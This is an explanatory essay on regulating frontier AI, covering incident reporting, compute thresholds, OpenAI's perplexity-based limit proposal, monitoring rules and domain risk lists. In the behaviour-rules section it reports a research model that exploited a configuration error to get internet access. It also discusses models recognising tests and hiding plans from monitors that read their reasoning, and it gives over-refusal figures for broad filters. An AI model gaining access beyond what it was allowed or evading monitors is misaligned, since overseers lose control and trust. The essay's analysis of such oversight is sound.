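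Incident reporting can spread such lessons beyond one company if the definition of an incident is broad enough to include harms that lawmakers did not expect. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, regardless of the task the model was helping with. California's SB 53 is narrower and reportedly did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

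It also matters who decides what to disclose. OpenAI's employees can flag safety incidents for possible publication, and its Safety Advisory Group considers any disagreement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). An outside body that received reports from every developer could notice a pattern in incidents that each company had seen only once. The danger of diacetyl might have taken much longer to discover if eight doctors had each seen one of the sick popcorn workers.

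Incident reports are less useful for slow harms. A model that gradually makes its users more dependent, or more inclined to believe propaganda, may never produce an event that anyone thinks to report.

### Training compute

Lawmakers can also regulate models by general ability, without deciding beforehand which abilities are dangerous. The AI Act does this by training compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

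Developers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data, then by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules.

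The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI applies its legal framework to the models these two laws cover. A general measure therefore determines which models are covered, and a list of harms determines much of the testing. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

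A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. REACH uses tonnage similarly, requiring more data on a substance as its volume increases. Both measures can miss something small and dangerous. A model trained on genetic sequences, for instance, could need far less compute than a chatbot and still pose a greater biological risk.

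A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. In three years a developer could reach the same ability with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users, but only after it notices the model.

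OpenAI's 2023 framework partly dealt with this problem. OpenAI said it would repeat its risk tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute adjusts the raw compute figure for better methods, so a developer who uses it has to estimate how much the methods have improved.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

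(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying the inverses gives 100, and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2, which is the model's perplexity on the phrase. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 would have a perplexity of about 1.6. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

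Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is 0 for perfect prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. They are for base models, which have finished pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text) but not the later training that turns them into products. The test text is OpenAI's code, which it kept out of the training data. The perplexities in the table are calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

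| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

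Pachocki argues that important new abilities keep appearing as perplexity falls, and that nobody could have predicted which would appear at which score. He expects more at the next level and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". A limit on perplexity would apply even to a model with abilities that nobody had thought to include in a list of domains.

He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not exceed it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and to make passing the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor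 the models.

The proposal leaves out most of what a regulator would need. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

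Pachocki gives four caveats about the measure:

- Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, a small fall in perplexity would mean a larger gain in intelligence.

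The third is the most serious for a safety threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. In July 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out, testing in a listed domain led OpenAI to apply its High safeguards for biology to a product for the first time. Perplexity alone would probably not have prompted that step.

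If developers agreed not to go below a certain perplexity, they would also have more reason to seek gains from reasoning and other later training, which perplexity does not measure. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal would have to detect those gains.

Comparing models from different companies is partly a technical problem. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so a sentence might be 10 tokens for one model and 5 for another. Two models that assigned the whole sentence the same probability would have log-perplexities that differed by a factor of two, because log-perplexity is an average per token. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and, with permission, the same test text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens,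 so that the choice of tokens no longer matters. Companies would still need a test text that all of them could use and none had trained on.

For now, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the test text is private code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays this objection from TechCrunch and notes that OpenAI has not said how anyone would enforce the limits. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. He also questions whether falling perplexity caused the advances in mathematics, since many aspects of the models were improving at the same time.

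Despite these objections, Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores. A researcher at the testing organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects these efficiency gains when they improve pretraining, even if the developer uses no more compute.

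Among the chemical rules, the nearest equivalent is the limit on total fluorine in the PFAS proposal. Both measures are broad and also cover harmless members of the group. But a fluorine reading at least shows which family of chemicals is present, whereas a perplexity score doesn't show which new ability a model has gained, so developers would still have to look for it.

### Rules for how a model behaves

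A developer can also require good behaviour from a model in every domain. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has asked for stronger evidence during training that its models behave as intended. It also uses monitoring, isolated computing environments and controls on what a model can access. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees or customers have the model, OpenAI relies more on alignment and access controls.

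Such rules can catch a failure whatever task the model is doing. On 20 September 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. It could do this without first deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

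OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer bears the burden of proof, as manufacturers do under a group ban on chemicals. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

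Monitors also need a description of bad behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards. This is another list, but of actions rather than subjects. It would cover a model that broke into a hospital's or a bank's computers, but not one that flattered a user into giving up medication.

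Rules of this kind do little to stop a harmful user when the model follows that user's instructions. When the dating-app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people, Claude was following instructions, so a monitor that checked only for disobedience would not have flagged it.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often and the main current methods of checking alignment to work less well. OpenAI therefore measures how reliably its monitors detect unsafe behaviour, and its September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

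The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on harmful purposes is similarly broad, but its inspectors have to infer intentions from equipment and stocks. An AI developer can often read a model's written reasoning, which is more direct evidence of intentions unless training has taught the model to hide its plans.

### The case for keeping lists

Safety staff can do little with an instruction to test for everything. In 2023, OpenAI gave three reasons for naming categories of risk. First, testers often have to adapt a model to a subject, for example with special prompts or extra training, to find out how much it could help a determined attacker. Second, naming a category helps the company decide which specialists to hire, since a virologist and a network engineer would design very different tests. Third, with a named category, the company can fit its safeguards to the danger, which reduces the need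 for "broader, more disruptive actions".

Separate categories also prevent a low score in one domain from hiding a high score in another. OpenAI's 2023 requirements applied as soon as any one category reached a given level. Perplexity, by contrast, is an average over a whole text, so a model could become much better at one dangerous task while its score hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of particular capabilities, but he criticises the company for not naming a concrete measure that developers could agree on.

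OpenAI's third reason matters most to ordinary users, because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose a developer handles 100 million harmless conversations a day, including 1 million about biology. Its filter wrongly blocks 1 in 200 of the harmless conversations it checks. If the filter checks only biology, it blocks 5,000 harmless conversations a day. If it checks everything at the same error rate, it blocks 500,000. The error rate would probably rise as well, since a filter for every kind of harm has to judge a much wider variety of requests. Excessive refusal was also the main side effect when Chen and colleagues tried to reduce ten failures together.

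A limit on general ability affects even more people. If developers stop at a certain perplexity, everyone has to wait for the better model, including doctors and mathematicians. By contrast, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it could concentrate extra protection on cyber abuse and release the model for other work.

Lists are also easier for outsiders to check. An auditor can ask whether a company tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, who ran the tests and what the results were. The auditor would find it much harder to establish that the company looked hard enough for dangers nobody can name. Chemical inspectors similarly prefer a substance that a laboratory can measure.

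These are good reasons to keep lists, but not to make every strong safeguard depend on them. OpenAI already mixes the two approaches. In August it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, because the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By November it was monitoring all internal tool use by its frontier models. But it still rates new models by category, and the strictest security rules it set in August were for cyber-related work. Under those rules, a model equally dangerous in an unlisted domain would not automatically have received the same protection.
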